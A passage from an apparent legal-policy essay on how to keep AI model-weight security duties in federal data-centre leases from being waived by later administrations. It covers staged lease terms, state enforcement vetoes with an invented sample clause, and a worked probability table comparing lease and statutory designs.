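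This stops a tenant from escaping the duty by selling the data centre, but the government can still waive it. A long lease also preserves weak terms as well as strong ones. A company that signs a 50-year lease in 2027 without any safety duty could rely on *Mobil* against a President who takes office in 2045, so officials who can't get good terms should keep the lease short.

Releasing the benefit in stages gives the government more chances to insist on the duty. The Idaho leases already have separate periods for development, construction and operation. An agency could require an approved security design before construction and a successful inspection before any model weights arrive. By the time a new President takes office, the tenant may already have paid for most of the security and have little reason to abandon it. Staging does less to protect the 30-day wait.

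Every stage also gives new officials a chance to relax the terms. The original lease should therefore set the conditions for every stage, including those a later administration will supervise. Renewal is harder to control in advance. In Idaho it depends on a formal review, and the officials conducting it could decide that security no longer matters.

### Letting a state object

A lease can make waiver harder by giving an outsider the right to enforce the duty. Courts will not readily infer such a right. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran health clinics sued drug companies for charging more than their agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit, because the agreements merely restated duties from a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue. A drafter should therefore name the outsider and spell out its powers,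 perhaps in words like these, which are invented:

> The State where the premises are located may ask a court to order the lessee to comply with paragraphs 2 to 4. The lessor and the lessee may not waive or weaken those paragraphs without the State's written consent.

The second sentence matters more than the first. Without it, the government and the developer could amend the lease and leave the state with nothing to enforce. A state is a better choice than a campaign group because it has elected leaders and can more easily handle confidential security reports. A rival developer would watch closely, but it would also be tempted to use its enforcement rights to delay a competitor's release.

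A secretary may not have the power to give a state this veto. A new administration would argue that its predecessor had given away discretion that Congress entrusted to a federal official. The veto also raises a democratic objection, because a governor could block a policy change that voters elected a President to make. Congress could largely answer both objections by authorising the veto.

States can also impose the duty through their own benefits and permits. In September 2026 the governor of Massachusetts ordered AI data centre developers to reach a "community benefits agreement" with local people before they could get various state permits, according to the law firm of Hontos and colleagues. A state could ask for weight security in such an agreement, though a long list of demands would make a legal challenge more likely. State governments change at different times from the federal one,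 so a new President would not automatically end both the federal and state duties.

Congress can pre-empt parallel state terms, and state law does not fully apply on some federal land, where those terms would be most useful as a backup. They are better suited to private data centres and the state's own purchases of AI.

### The odds over three changes of administration

In an invented example, an agency puts the two-part duty into a long lease at its own discretion, and each new administration has a 50% chance of permanently waiving it. The chance that the duty survives three changes of administration is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If a statute sets the duty instead, and each new administration brings a 10% chance of repeal, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

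The statute loses much of its advantage if officials can ignore it. If each new administration that keeps the law has a 30% chance of not enforcing it, the chance of unbroken enforcement falls to about 25%. There would still be a 73% chance that the law remains in place for a later President to enforce.

The table adds the two ways of involving a state. It assumes that the state government also changes three times, has the same 50% chance of abandoning the duty each time, and decides independently.

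| Design | Chance of losing the duty at each change | Chance that the duty survives three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lease term that the agency can waive | 50% | 12.5% |
| Separate federal and state terms | 50% for each term | 23.4% that at least one survives |
| Lease term that needs the state's consent to waive | 25% | 42.2% |
| Statute that officials may not enforce | 37% | 25.0% for unbroken enforcement |
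| Statute that officials always enforce | 10% | 72.9% |

The state's veto protects the conditions better than a separate state term because both governments must agree to the waiver at the same time. With separate terms, each government can end its own duty in a different year, and the example includes no way to restore either duty.

Real decisions are not independent in this way. Two presidents from the same party may both keep a condition. A condition is much less likely to be dropped if both parties support it, as the checks on foreign ownership suggest, and more likely to be dropped if voters associate it with one president.

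Writing the lease term can be worthwhile even in the 12.5% case. If administrations change every four years, the term would be in force for an average of 7.5 of the first 16 years, compared with almost 14 for a statute that officials always enforce. The agency should make the tenant install the expensive security in the first four years, the only period when the lease term is certain to apply.
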